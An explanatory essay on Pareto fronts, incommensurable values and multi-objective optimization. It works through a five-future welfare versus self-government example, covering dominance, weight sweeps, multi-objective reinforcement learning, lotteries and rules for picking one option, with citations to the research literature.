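# Pareto fronts as a model of choosing among incommensurable outcomes

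## What is a Pareto front, and when are two outcomes unranked?

Multi-objective optimization studies how to find good options when several goals conflict. An ordinary optimizer returns the option that scores highest on a single number. With two or more objectives, there is often no single best option, because what does best on one objective does badly on another. The search then returns the several options that remain unbeaten, which make up the Pareto front. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and engineer who introduced the comparison behind it, and is now used in work on wind farms, reservoirs, drug design and public policy.

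*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the problem of deciding how far a donor's liver may travel. Sharing livers nationally gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys cost money and put the organ at risk. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US registry data, recording total deaths, inequality of access between regions, transport distance, and the distribution of transplants by severity of illness. Some policies were worse than another policy on at least one measure and better on none, so there was no reason to keep them. Among the rest, switching to a policy that did better on one measure meant accepting a worse result on another, and the researchers left that choice to the policy community.

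A research team can reasonably stop there, but somebody still has to adopt a policy. The same problem arises wherever goals conflict. It would arise on a very large scale if a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, could bring about any of several futures and none was better than the others on everything people value. What should happen then depends partly on what "unranked" means, and engineers and philosophers don't always mean the same thing by it.

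### Dominance and the front

Suppose every possible outcome gets a score on each of m objectives, with higher scores better. The list of its scores, u = (u₁, …, uₘ), is its objective vector. An outcome with vector u Pareto-dominates an outcome with vector v if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i, and uⱼ > vⱼ for at least one j.

The Pareto front is the set of objective vectors of all feasible (available) outcomes that no feasible outcome dominates. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it for objectives that are to be maximized. Much of the literature, including *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2026), minimizes objectives instead, which reverses the inequalities but doesn't change the substance of the definition.

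Five imagined futures each have a score from 0 to 10 for material welfare and another for self-government, the extent to which people run their own affairs.

| Future | Material welfare | Self-government | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| E | 3 | 7 | No, C dominates it |

People in A live in plenty but decide almost nothing for themselves, while people in D decide everything for themselves but have very little. C scores higher than E on both objectives, 4 to 3 and 8 to 7, so C dominates E and E is not on the Pareto front.

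The other four outcomes, A (10,1), B (7,4), C (4,8) and D (1,10), form the front. A has the highest welfare score and D the highest self-government score, so nothing dominates either. Only A scores at least as high as B on welfare, but it scores lower on self-government, 1 to 4. Only D scores at least as high as C on self-government, but it scores lower on welfare, 1 to 4.

The ideal point combines the best score on each objective, which here gives (10,10). No available future reaches it. If one did, it would dominate all the others and there would be nothing left to decide. (The opposite corner, which combines the worst scores found on the front, is the nadir point, here (1,1).)

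Dropping E is safe for anyone who is always better satisfied when one score rises and the other stays the same, however much they care about each. As *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) points out, a dominated option can never have the higher utility for such a person. We can therefore prefer C to E without knowing whether people care more about welfare or self-government. We also don't need a common unit for the two, because dominance only compares welfare with welfare and self-government with self-government.

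But discarding a dominated outcome is safe only for the objectives on the list. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, illustrate this with four cars. A buyer who wants a low price and a high top speed can cross off the Lincoln limousine (60,000 euros, 130 km/h), because the BMW is cheaper and faster (50,000 euros, 210 km/h). If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln is back on the front. E could return in the same way if it had some merit that neither score captures, such as a healthier natural world. But if A beats C on one objective and C beats A on another, adding a third objective cannot rank them. Listing more of what people value therefore tends to leave more outcomes on the front, so a fuller description of the futures tends to make a single winner less likely.

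Whether an outcome is on the front also depends on what else is available. In the car example, if a buyer refuses silver cars, the BMW is no longer an option and the Lincoln joins the front. Likewise, if C were impossible, E would join A, B and D on the front. E is unranked against all three, since each does better than E on one objective and worse on the other. Dominance ranks only one of the ten pairs among the five futures, C over E.

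### Completeness and incommensurability

Decision theorists usually start from one relation, "at least as good as", and define the rest from it. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, does this for preferences. An agent strictly prefers x to y when x is at least as good as y but the reverse isn't true. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable for that agent. The completeness axiom rules out incomparability, so for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

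Standard decision theory assumes completeness, but people have long doubted this assumption. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman). He thought that completeness, like the other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real people, and he could not see why rationality should require it.

There is some evidence on the descriptive half of this. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) uses a definition of completeness that amounts to saying a person's choices stay the same over time and under irrelevant changes. Experimental psychologists have found that preferences shift even over very short periods, though that alone might only be noise around a complete ranking. They have also found that preferences shift systematically with how the options are presented, which is harder to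 explain as noise. None of this bears much on Aumann's other doubt, since people could be falling short of a standard they ought to meet.

The dominance ordering is incomplete. If "at least as good as" means "at least as good on every objective", then neither A nor C is at least as good as the other. Hayes and colleagues point out that vectors of values give only a partial ordering, so finding the best option requires further information about how to prioritize the objectives. A function that turns each vector into one number would supply that information, and the simplest such function is a weighted sum. But an incomplete ordering of vectors does not show that anyone's preferences are incomplete, because someone may prefer C to A without hesitation even though dominance does not rank them.

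The case that interests philosophers is where the gap lies in the preferences or the values themselves. In Wang's sense, two options are incommensurable when neither is better than (or preferred to) the other and they are not equal. Writers use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) favours keeping "incommensurable" for things that lack a common cardinal measure, which may still have an order. For the ancient Greeks, the side and diagonal of a square had no common unit, but the diagonal is longer. On that usage, pairs with no order at all are "incomparable". Emmerich and Deutz call two cars incomparable whenever neither dominates the other, whatever a buyer might think of them. "Unranked" is a safer word for any pair that a given ordering leaves open, because it implies nothing about the reason.

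### The small-improvement test

When neither of two options is better, the usual way to tell whether they are incommensurable or equally good is the small-improvement test. In the standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a bit more pay, would make it better than the musical one. To many people the improved legal career does not seem better, and if they are right, the original careers were not equal.

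The argument is older than the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa.

The same test works on the five futures. Let A+ be a version of A with slightly more self-government, at (10, 1.5). A+ dominates A because it has the same welfare and more self-government. If A and C were equal, A+ would also dominate C. But neither A+ nor C dominates the other, because A+ has more welfare (10 to 4) and much less self-government (1.5 to 8). A and C are therefore not equal in the dominance ordering.

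The original data already contain an example of this. E and A are unranked, and C and A are also unranked, even though C is better than E in both respects. Two outcomes that are each unranked with a third can therefore be ranked against each other, whereas two things equal to a third must be equal to each other. This is presumably why Raz, as Boot notes, called the phenomenon a "failure of transitivity".

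This result is weaker than it looks, however, because the dominance ordering counts two outcomes as equal only if their scores are identical, so any unranked pair will pass the test. Even a large improvement can leave a pair unranked. If A's self-government score rises from 1 to 7.9, A still does not dominate C, although hardly anyone who cared about both objectives would hesitate between (10,7.9) and (4,8). Lederman calls it implausible for many applications that trade-offs always produce incomparability, and adds that those who defend incomplete preferences generally accept that a large enough improvement in one option will make it preferable.

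Philosophers apply the test to judgments about value, where it can fail. It matters a good deal if someone who understands both careers and cares about what each offers still finds the improved one no better than its rival. We can't tell from the scores whether anyone would judge A+ and C that way. Even if someone clearly did, there would still be a dispute about what to conclude. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang points out that the usual accounts all assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, while others think such cases are merely vague.

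### Why a pair might be unranked

Dominance eliminates the clearly worse outcomes, but choosing among the rest requires another method. The right method depends on why the remaining pairs are unranked, and there are at least three very different explanations.

Two outcomes may be unranked simply because nobody has asked people which they prefer. Moving from A to C gives up six points of welfare and gains seven of self-government. People might know whether they would accept that exchange, but dominance doesn't depend on their answer. Wang gives an extreme case, in which preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, though no sane person finds the choice hard. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir where farmers want stored water for irrigation and people on the shore want protection from floods. They recommend computing the good options before anyone states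 a preference, then letting a council or government choose among them. If two outcomes are unranked only because nobody has asked, asking people which they prefer is enough to rank them.

Or the trade-off may be unknown, even to the people whose preferences count. The operators of a wind farm want more power and less wear on the turbines. Hayes and colleagues note that the link between control actions, mechanical loads and later costs is still an open problem, so the operators cannot say exactly how much wear an extra unit of power is worth. They would need better engineering knowledge to answer, so asking them again would not help much. Something similar could hold for A and C if people had no idea what life with a self-government score of 1 would be like. A few philosophers, the epistemicists, go further and hold that in every hard choice one option is better or the two are equal, and we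 just do not know which.

The remaining possibility is that there is no fact about which outcome is better. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would have been hard even if the student could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, because the difficulty lies in weighing the two values against each other. Wang reports that most philosophers who work on the subject agree, but rejects epistemicism without arguing against it in the paper. If Wang is right, there is no ranking for a survey or further research to uncover.

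All three explanations produce the same four points on the same front, and different pairs could have different explanations. People might have a firm view about A and D that nobody has asked for, and no view about B and C. Asking them would help, but a person who answers "I can't say" may lack information or have no preference. Someone who does state a preference might have stated a different one if the question had been worded differently.

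## How does an algorithm produce a set of solutions instead of one?

With only five futures, we can find the front by comparing every pair. Engineers rarely have such a list. There are far too many ways to drive a truck down a motorway to list them all, and nobody knows how well each one scores until someone tries or simulates it. The algorithm therefore has to search and return several good options.

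### Sweeping the weights

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary optimizer many times, weighting the objectives differently each time. Engineers call any function that turns a vector into one number a scalarization. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on material welfare, and let 1 − w be the weight on self-government. A then scores 10w + 1(1 − w), or 1 + 9w, and the others are scored the same way.

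| Future | Weighted sum | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 1) | 1 + 9w | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| B (7, 4) | 4 + 3w | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| C (4, 8) | 8 − 4w | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| D (1, 10) | 10 − 9w | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

D and C tie when 10 − 9w = 8 − 4w, which gives w = 0.40. C and A tie when 8 − 4w = 1 + 9w, which gives w = 7/13, or about 0.54. So D scores highest when w is below 0.40, C when w is between 0.40 and 7/13, and A when w is above 7/13.

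B doesn't score highest at any weight, because it beats A only if w is below 0.5 and beats C only if w is above 4/7 (about 0.57). It comes closest at w = 7/13, where it scores 5.62 and A and C both score 5.85. Yet nothing dominates B, and someone who wanted a fair amount of both goods might well choose it.

No choice of weights selects B, because B lies below the straight line from A to C. If we plot welfare on the horizontal axis and self-government on the vertical, that line passes through (7, 4.5), while B is at (7, 4). For any given weights, points with the same weighted sum also lie on a straight line, and maximizing the sum means moving that line outwards until it reaches the last available future. Whatever its slope, the line reaches at least one of A and C after it passes B. If B had a self-government score of 4.6, it would win for some weights.

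A, C and D are supported points, meaning that each is best under some weighted sum, and B is unsupported. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) uses the term "convex coverage set" for the smallest set that contains a winner for every possible weighting. Here it consists of A, C and D. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) contrasts it with the Pareto coverage set, which covers the whole front and so includes B. The Pareto coverage set is the right target if people's preferences might follow any function that rises with the scores.

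Leaving B out is therefore harmless only if people value the futures by a weighted sum. That is a strong assumption, because it means that one more point of self-government is worth the same amount of welfare to people who have almost no self-government as to people who already have plenty.

A sweep also needs a way to pick the weights. Trying every tenth from 0 to 1 takes eleven runs in the example, and most of them return A or D again. Pathare and colleagues build on linear support, a method that needs fewer runs. Its first two runs each put all the weight on a different objective, which finds A and D. Those two tie at w = 0.5 with a score of 5.5, so the next run uses that weight and finds C, with a score of 6. C ties with D at 0.40 and with A at 7/13, and runs at those two weights find nothing better, so the search can stop after five runs.

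The algorithm can stop because each future's weighted sum is a straight line in w, and the best achievable score at each w is the highest of those lines. Engineers call the weights at which the best known futures tie corner weights. Between two neighbouring corner weights, any improvement over the known futures must be largest at one end, so if there is none at either end, there is none in between.

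### Keeping a population

Another approach compares solutions by dominance instead of using weights. The classic example is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It starts with a population of, say, 100 random candidate solutions and scores each one on every objective. It then creates 100 more by combining parts of existing candidates and making small random changes.

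Next, the algorithm sorts all 200 candidates into layers. The first layer contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm sets those aside, forms the second layer from the undominated candidates among the rest, and continues until it has placed them all. It then fills the next generation one layer at a time, starting with the first, until it has 100 members. If only part of a layer fits, the algorithm picks the candidates with the most empty space around them, so that the solutions spread out along the front. It then repeats the process with the new generation.

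Suppose a population had room for only three of the five futures. A, B, C and D form the first layer and E the second, so the algorithm drops E first and then has to drop one more. It keeps the two extremes, A and D, and compares the gaps around B and C. B's neighbours, A and C, are 6 points apart on welfare and 7 on self-government, for a total of 13. C's neighbours, B and D, are 6 apart on each, for a total of 12. C is more crowded, so the algorithm drops it and keeps B, which no weighted sum would select. This choice depends only on how evenly the survivors cover the front, not on whether B is a better future than C.

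The first layer contains the candidates that no other candidate produced by the search dominates, but solutions the search didn't produce might dominate them. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted recorded robot movements by dominance and kept the top two layers as high-quality training data, while noting that these layers might not be optimal in any absolute sense.

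The members of a population can also be learned behaviours. In *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024), each member is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, that controls a simulated robot. The method divides the space of scores into sectors, identifies the best few policies in each sector and picks one of them at random to improve. It then looks for a small change to that policy that raises every objective at once. If no such change exists, the policy meets a necessary condition for being on the front, though it may still not be on it. Later in training, the method devotes half its effort to policies next to the largest gaps in the front. On seven robot tasks, Hu and Luo report better and more stable fronts than those of the leading earlier method.

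However, a large population takes a lot of computation and memory, especially with many objectives, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GraphAllocBench*. A user also can't ask for a particular trade-off directly, but has to look through the solutions in the population.

### Learning one policy for every weight

In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent learns by trial and error from a vector of rewards, one for each objective, instead of a single reward. Each point on the front represents a policy, and its coordinates are the policy's expected total reward on each objective. An engineer can train a separate policy for each weighting of the objectives. More recent systems often use a single preference-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input, so changing the weights changes its behaviour without further training.

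Pathare and colleagues trained an agent to drive a heavy truck on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent had eight possible actions, such as lengthening the gap to the vehicle in front or changing lanes. Its three rewards, all measured in money, were revenue for finishing the trip minus the cost of any collision, the driver's pay, and the cost of energy. Training ran for 100 rounds of 10,000 steps. In each round, the algorithm picked the corner weight that seemed to offer the most improvement and used it for about half the practice. It used weights from earlier rounds for the rest.

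To trace the front, the researchers then entered 500 evenly spaced weightings and ran five trips with each. The cheapest policies cost 0.0012 euros per metre in empty, medium and heavy traffic, which matched the optimum they had calculated for a truck at constant speed. They excluded every policy that had collisions, because an early crash keeps energy and wage costs very low and would have made the policy look cheap. They tested the policies only on simulated highways, so we can infer little about city driving.

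*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model. Its system, MAESTRO, writes the weights into the prompt, for example as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, other AI models score each answer on each objective, and the language model learns to maximize the weighted sum of these scores. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights it added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused to answer.

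The difficulty is deciding which weightings to train on. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weightings worked for harmlessness against helpfulness, but made the front collapse for humour against helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore shifts its training towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst. The researchers tested it on two sets of assistant tasks and one set of summarizing tasks, using LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. Training took 8.95 hours on one graphics processor, against 101.94 hours for eleven separate models, one for each weighting tested. A single model that handles every weighting thus took about as long to train as one of the eleven, and its fronts were as good or better.

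AI models scored the answers, so these results don't show that people would agree with the trade-offs. Lee and colleagues re-scored the answers with AI models not used in training, and MAESTRO still scored higher. They also note that training on a weighted sum leads to supported points, provided every weight is positive. If a weight is zero, a dominated option can tie for the highest weighted sum. For example, if w = 1, a future at (10, 0.5) would tie with A.

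Researchers usually judge a set of solutions by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all the score combinations that at least one solution matches or beats, measured from a reference point such as (0, 0). A, B, C and D together cover an area of 49. A method that finds all of them except B covers only 40.

But a high hypervolume doesn't guarantee that each request gets a good answer. Jiang and colleagues tested several preference-conditioned systems on problems in which a city divides limited resources among competing needs. One system had the highest hypervolume on most problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of the solutions it returned were undominated by its other solutions. A decision-maker (the person or body whose preferences settle the matter) who entered one set of weights would usually have received a solution when the same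 system could have produced another that was better on at least one objective and worse on none.

Users may also prefer to state their priorities in words rather than numbers. The robot policy of Yang and colleagues accepts both numerical weights and phrases such as "run economically". Removing the numbers clearly worsened the results, while removing the phrases changed little on most tasks. The phrases came from fixed templates, so this is a weak test of how people would describe their own priorities.

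### What chance adds

So far, every option on the front has been a definite future. Suppose the algorithm can also choose a lottery. An even lottery over A and C has an expected welfare of (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and an expected self-government of (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. This dominates B, which has the same welfare but only 4 for self-government. The expected vector of any lottery that gives A a probability from 1/2 to 4/7, and C the rest, also dominates B. If lotteries count as options and we judge them by their expected values, B is no longer on the front, which becomes two straight segments, from D to C and from C to A.

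Reinforcement learning often allows this kind of randomness, because a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions instead of always taking the same one in a given situation. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) describes the set of expected vectors that such policies can achieve as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents. It credits Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, with proving that the set is convex. The result holds for problems with finitely many situations and actions. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the front lies on the boundary of this shape. B was unsupported because it sat in a dent between A and C. Once lotteries fill in the dents, every point on the front is best under some weighted sum, so varying the weights can recover the whole front.

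At w = 7/13, A and C have the same weighted sum, and so does every lottery over them. The optimizer can return any of these, but in practice it tends to return A or C. Kubo and colleagues tried 100 different weightings on a small problem with four situations and two actions, and the weighted sum found only the corners of the front. Raising w from just below 7/13 to just above it switches the answer from C to A, and self-government falls from 8 to 1. Someone who wanted an average between the two would struggle to get it by adjusting the weights.

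Kubo and colleagues avoid this by replacing the weighted sum with a curved function, under which each weighting has exactly one best expected vector and a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly. They compared six methods on eight standard tasks. Their method produced a clearly fuller front than the weighted sum, with an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume against 4.25. The benefit to users is less certain, because on a measure of how useful the solutions would be to users with various preferences, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error.

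If the agent isn't allowed to randomize, the dents in the front return. Jiang and colleagues ran their trained policies without randomness on problems they had designed to have dented or broken fronts. Their system had trouble with these problems, even though it used the same kind of curved function.

### The average outcome and the actual outcome

The even lottery between A and C beats B only if we treat its average scores, (7, 4.5), as an outcome. People would actually live in either A or C, and neither future has those scores.

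There are two ways to value a lottery when a utility function u turns each vector of scores X into one number. One is to average the scores and then apply u, which gives u(E[X]). The MORL literature calls this "scalarised expected returns". The other is to apply u to each possible result and then take the average, which gives E[u(X)], or "expected scalarised returns".

For a weighted sum, the utility of the expected vector always equals the expected utility. With equal weights, an even lottery between A and C is worth 5.75 either way. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the two criteria can recommend different policies when the utility function is not linear. Suppose utility is the product of the two scores, so that a future needs a reasonable amount of both to do well. B is then worth 7 × 4 = 28. The utility of the lottery's expected vector is 7 × 4.5 = 31.5, so the lottery seems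 better than B. But A is worth 10 and C is worth 32, so the lottery's expected utility is only 21, and B is better.

The two criteria also lead to different choices when all the futures are available. Expected utility is highest when C is chosen for certain, at 32, because the average of several utilities can't exceed the highest of them. The utility of the expected vector is highest for a lottery with a 5/21 chance of A and C otherwise. The lottery's expected vector is about (5.4, 6.3), which has a product of 34.4. Choosing by this criterion therefore means giving up a certain utility of 32 and accepting about a 24% chance of ending up with 10.

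Judging a policy by the utility of its expected vector can make sense if the results accumulate. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends this when the same user runs the policy many times, since good results on one run can make up for bad results on another. In the survey's example, one policy has an expected return 50% higher than another's on both objectives, but a utility of zero on every run. The user should prefer the first policy over many runs whose returns add up, but the second is better for a single run.

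Even when runs are repeated, the same survey recommends expected utility if each run serves a different person. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that offers a better chance of a cure but has side effects. A hospital may use the treatment thousands of times, but each patient cares about their own result and gets no benefit from a good average.

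For a choice made only once, the right criterion is the expected utility of the realized vector. Hayes and colleagues recommend it whenever a user's utility comes from a single run. Choosing one future for everyone would be such a case, because there would be no later draws to offset a bad one.

This affects which options are on the front, as well as the final choice among them. Comparing averages removes B, even though some people would rationally prefer B to the lottery that dominates it. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) addresses this for policies that will run only once and users whose utility function is unknown. It replaces ordinary dominance with a version that compares the whole distribution of possible results. The lottery does not dominate B under such a comparison, because the lottery has a 50% chance of scoring 1 on self-government, whereas B guarantees 4.

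Suppose someone finds any future unacceptable if its welfare is below 6 or its self-government is below 3. B is the only future that meets both minimums. The lottery's average meets them too, but A falls short on self-government and C on welfare, so either draw would give the person an unacceptable future. An algorithm that compared only averages would have discarded B before the person could choose it.

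## Which rules reduce the set to a single choice?

Two minimums like these leave only one option. Usually several options remain, and engineers then apply a rule to choose one. Most rules are scalarizations, which combine the scores into a single number, while a few compare the scores in a fixed order. The common rules lead to different choices, and every point on our front is chosen by at least one of them.

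### Adding up scores and measuring shortfalls

A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 on welfare and 0.4 on self-government picks A, which scores 6.4 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1), against 5.8 for B, 5.6 for C and 4.6 for D. Under these weights, one point of welfare is always worth 1.5 points of self-government, so enough welfare can make up for any lack of self-government.

The weighted Chebyshev rule can use the same weights and give a different answer. It measures how far each future falls short of the ideal point (10,10) on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and counts only the larger result. The best future is the one with the smallest value of

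max(0.6 × (10 − welfare), 0.4 × (10 − self-government)).

B falls short of the ideal by 3 on welfare and 6 on self-government. Multiplied by their weights of 0.6 and 0.4, these shortfalls become 1.8 and 2.4, and the larger of the two, 2.4, is B's distance from the ideal. The distance is 3.6 for both A and C and 5.4 for D. The rule therefore picks B, which no weighted sum can select.

The Chebyshev rule is meant to keep any objective from falling too far behind, but it gives no credit for improvements in the other objectives. Raising C's self-government from 8 to 10 would leave its distance at 3.6, because C falls furthest short on welfare. For the same reason, a future at (6,4) would tie with B at 2.4 even though B dominates it. Emmerich and Deutz describe the usual way to break such ties, which is to add a very small multiple of the summed scores. They also point out that varying the weights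 lets the rule reach every point on a front. In the example, it picks D when the weight on welfare is below 2/11 (about 0.18), C from there to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.75, and A above that.

Decision-makers can also replace the ideal point with their own target. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) traces this idea to Wierzbicki, who in 1982 interpreted the target as a set of satisfactory levels, which need not be the best attainable. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) gives the rule for objectives to be maximized, which is to choose the option whose smallest weighted surplus over the target is largest, counting a shortfall as a negative surplus. With equal weights and a target of (6,5), the rule picks B, which misses by one point on self-government, while every other future misses by at least two on something. With a target of (5,7),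 it picks C. The decision-maker's values enter mainly through the target, and the rule assumes that the target means something to them.

### Multiplying the scores

We can also choose the future with the highest product of its two scores, the same product we used to value lotteries. This rule favors balance and selects C, at 32, ahead of B at 28 and A and D at 10 each. It treats equal percentage gains as equally valuable, so doubling self-government from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling it from 4 to 8, or as doubling welfare.

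The rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Two people try to agree on an outcome, and if they fail, each gets a fallback payoff known as the disagreement point. Nash's solution maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks. It considers only outcomes that leave neither person below their fallback. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* states Nash's theorem that this is the only solution satisfying four axioms. As *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) sets them out, the solution must be undominated, treat people in identical positions alike, and stay the same if either person's payoffs switch to a new unit or zero point. The remaining axiom requires that removing options other than the winner never changes the winner.

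The theorem is about people, so using it here means treating welfare and self-government as if they were two parties to a negotiation. According to *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), theorists usually assume a closed, convex set to ensure that the solution exists and is unique. Four separate futures don't form a convex set, so ties can occur. If we measure from (1,0), for example, B and C both score 24.

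*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) also discusses weighted versions of Nash's rule, which raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. With weights of 0.6 on welfare and 0.4 on self-government, B scores 5.6, C 5.3, A 4.0 and D 2.5, so the rule selects B. Adding the scores with the same weights selected A. Some options on the front can't be selected by a weighted product. If B's self-government were 2 instead of 4, for example, B would still be on the front, but no weights would give it the highest product measured from (0,0).

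### Priorities, floors and knees

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives and uses the lower-ranked ones only to break ties. It picks A if welfare comes first and D if self-government comes first. The rule doesn't require an exchange rate, but it makes even the smallest gain on the first objective outweigh any loss on the second. Someone who put welfare first, for example, would have to prefer a future at (10.01, 0) to the ideal point.

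A less drastic rule sets a floor on self-government and chooses the future with the most welfare among those that meet it. Engineers call this the ε-constraint method, where ε is the floor. A floor of 4 leaves B, C, D and E, and B has the most welfare. A floor of 5 excludes B, so the rule selects C. Depending on where the floor is set between 0 and 10, the rule can select any of the four futures on the front. The assumption is that self-government matters enormously up to the floor and not at all beyond it, except perhaps to break ties. With a floor of 4, the fact that C has twice as much self-government as B doesn't affect the choice.

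Floors can also produce a single choice where weighted sums cannot. Emmerich and Deutz consider enclosing a large rectangular field with a short fence. Every square is on the front, since no other rectangle encloses as much area with the same length of fence. But the weighted sum has no best answer, because area grows faster than perimeter, so a big enough square always beats a smaller one. If the area must be at least 10, the shortest fence encloses a square with sides of about 3.2.

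Leximin selects the future whose lowest score is highest, and breaks ties by comparing the next lowest scores. B and C both have a lowest score of 4, but C's other score is 8 and B's is 7, so leximin selects C. In egalitarian ethics, the rule gives priority to the worst-off person. Applying it to objectives instead of people assumes that a 4 for welfare is as bad as a 4 for self-government.

Some engineers look for a "knee", a point on the front where gaining a little on one objective means losing a lot on another. *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (2020) suggests that this trade-off attracts decision-makers to knees, but notes that a front may have several. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes one method, which is to normalize the front, draw a line between its two ends and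 take the point farthest from it. In the example, the line from A to D passes through B, while C lies outside it, so C is the knee. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) instead defines a knee as the point where the best exchange available by moving away is poorest. That is also C. Its best exchange is a move to A, which gains six points of welfare but loses seven of self-government, whereas every other future on the front has a move that gains more points than it loses.

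Choosing the knee of a front involves a judgment about how much each objective matters, even though a plot of the front doesn't show the weights. With two objectives, the point farthest outside the line joining the front's endpoints is the one with the highest equally weighted sum of normalized scores.

### What the answers depend on

Suppose we had scored self-government out of 100 instead of 10. The futures would be the same, but A would be written (10,10), B (7,40), C (4,80) and D (1,100). We would rescale the ideal point and any floors to match.

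| Rule | Original choice | Choice with self-government out of 100 | Always undominated? | Can it select unsupported points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6/0.4 | A | D | Yes, with positive weights | No |
| Weighted Chebyshev, 0.6/0.4 | B | D | With a tie-breaker | Yes, all of them |
| Product, from (0,0) | C | C | Yes, if scores are positive | Some |
| Welfare first | A | A | Yes | No |
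| Self-government first | D | D | Yes | No |
| Self-government floor of 4, then 40 | B | B | With a tie-breaker | Yes, all of them |
| Self-government floor of 5, then 50 | C | C | With a tie-breaker | Yes, all of them |
| Leximin | C | A | Yes | Some |
| Knee, farthest outside the line | C | C | Yes | No |

The weighted sum switches from A to D, the opposite end of the front, because D now scores 40.6 and A scores 10. Leximin moves the other way, from C to A. With self-government scores this large, welfare is the lowest score in B, C and D and ties for lowest in A, so leximin picks the future with the most welfare.

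Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, stresses that a weight has no fixed meaning apart from the scale it multiplies. If the self-government scores are multiplied by ten, someone who wants to keep the original trade-off has to divide the weight on self-government by ten, from 0.4 to 0.04, and A then wins again. So "welfare matters 60% and self-government 40%" describes someone's values only if we also know what a point on each scale represents.

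Normalizing each objective, so that the worst score on the front becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, removes the effect of the units. Wolfert objects that it doesn't make a tenth of one range as valuable as a tenth of the other. Normalizing also makes the choice depend on options that nobody would pick. With a weight of 0.52 on welfare, C beats A by 0.55 to 0.52 after normalizing. Suppose D, which wasn't winning, then proves impossible. C now has the lowest welfare and the highest self-government on the remaining front, and when we normalize again, A beats C by 0.52 to 0.48.

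The product rule doesn't have this problem as long as its reference point stays fixed. Changing the unit of one score multiplies every product by the same factor, as *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains, so the order stays the same. But the choice does depend on the reference point. Suppose a welfare score of 3 is bare subsistence, and we count only welfare above that level. The reference point moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0), D drops out, and the products become 7 for A, 16 for B and 8 for C, so B now wins. A reference point of (6.5, 0) would make A win, and (0, 7.5) would make D win.

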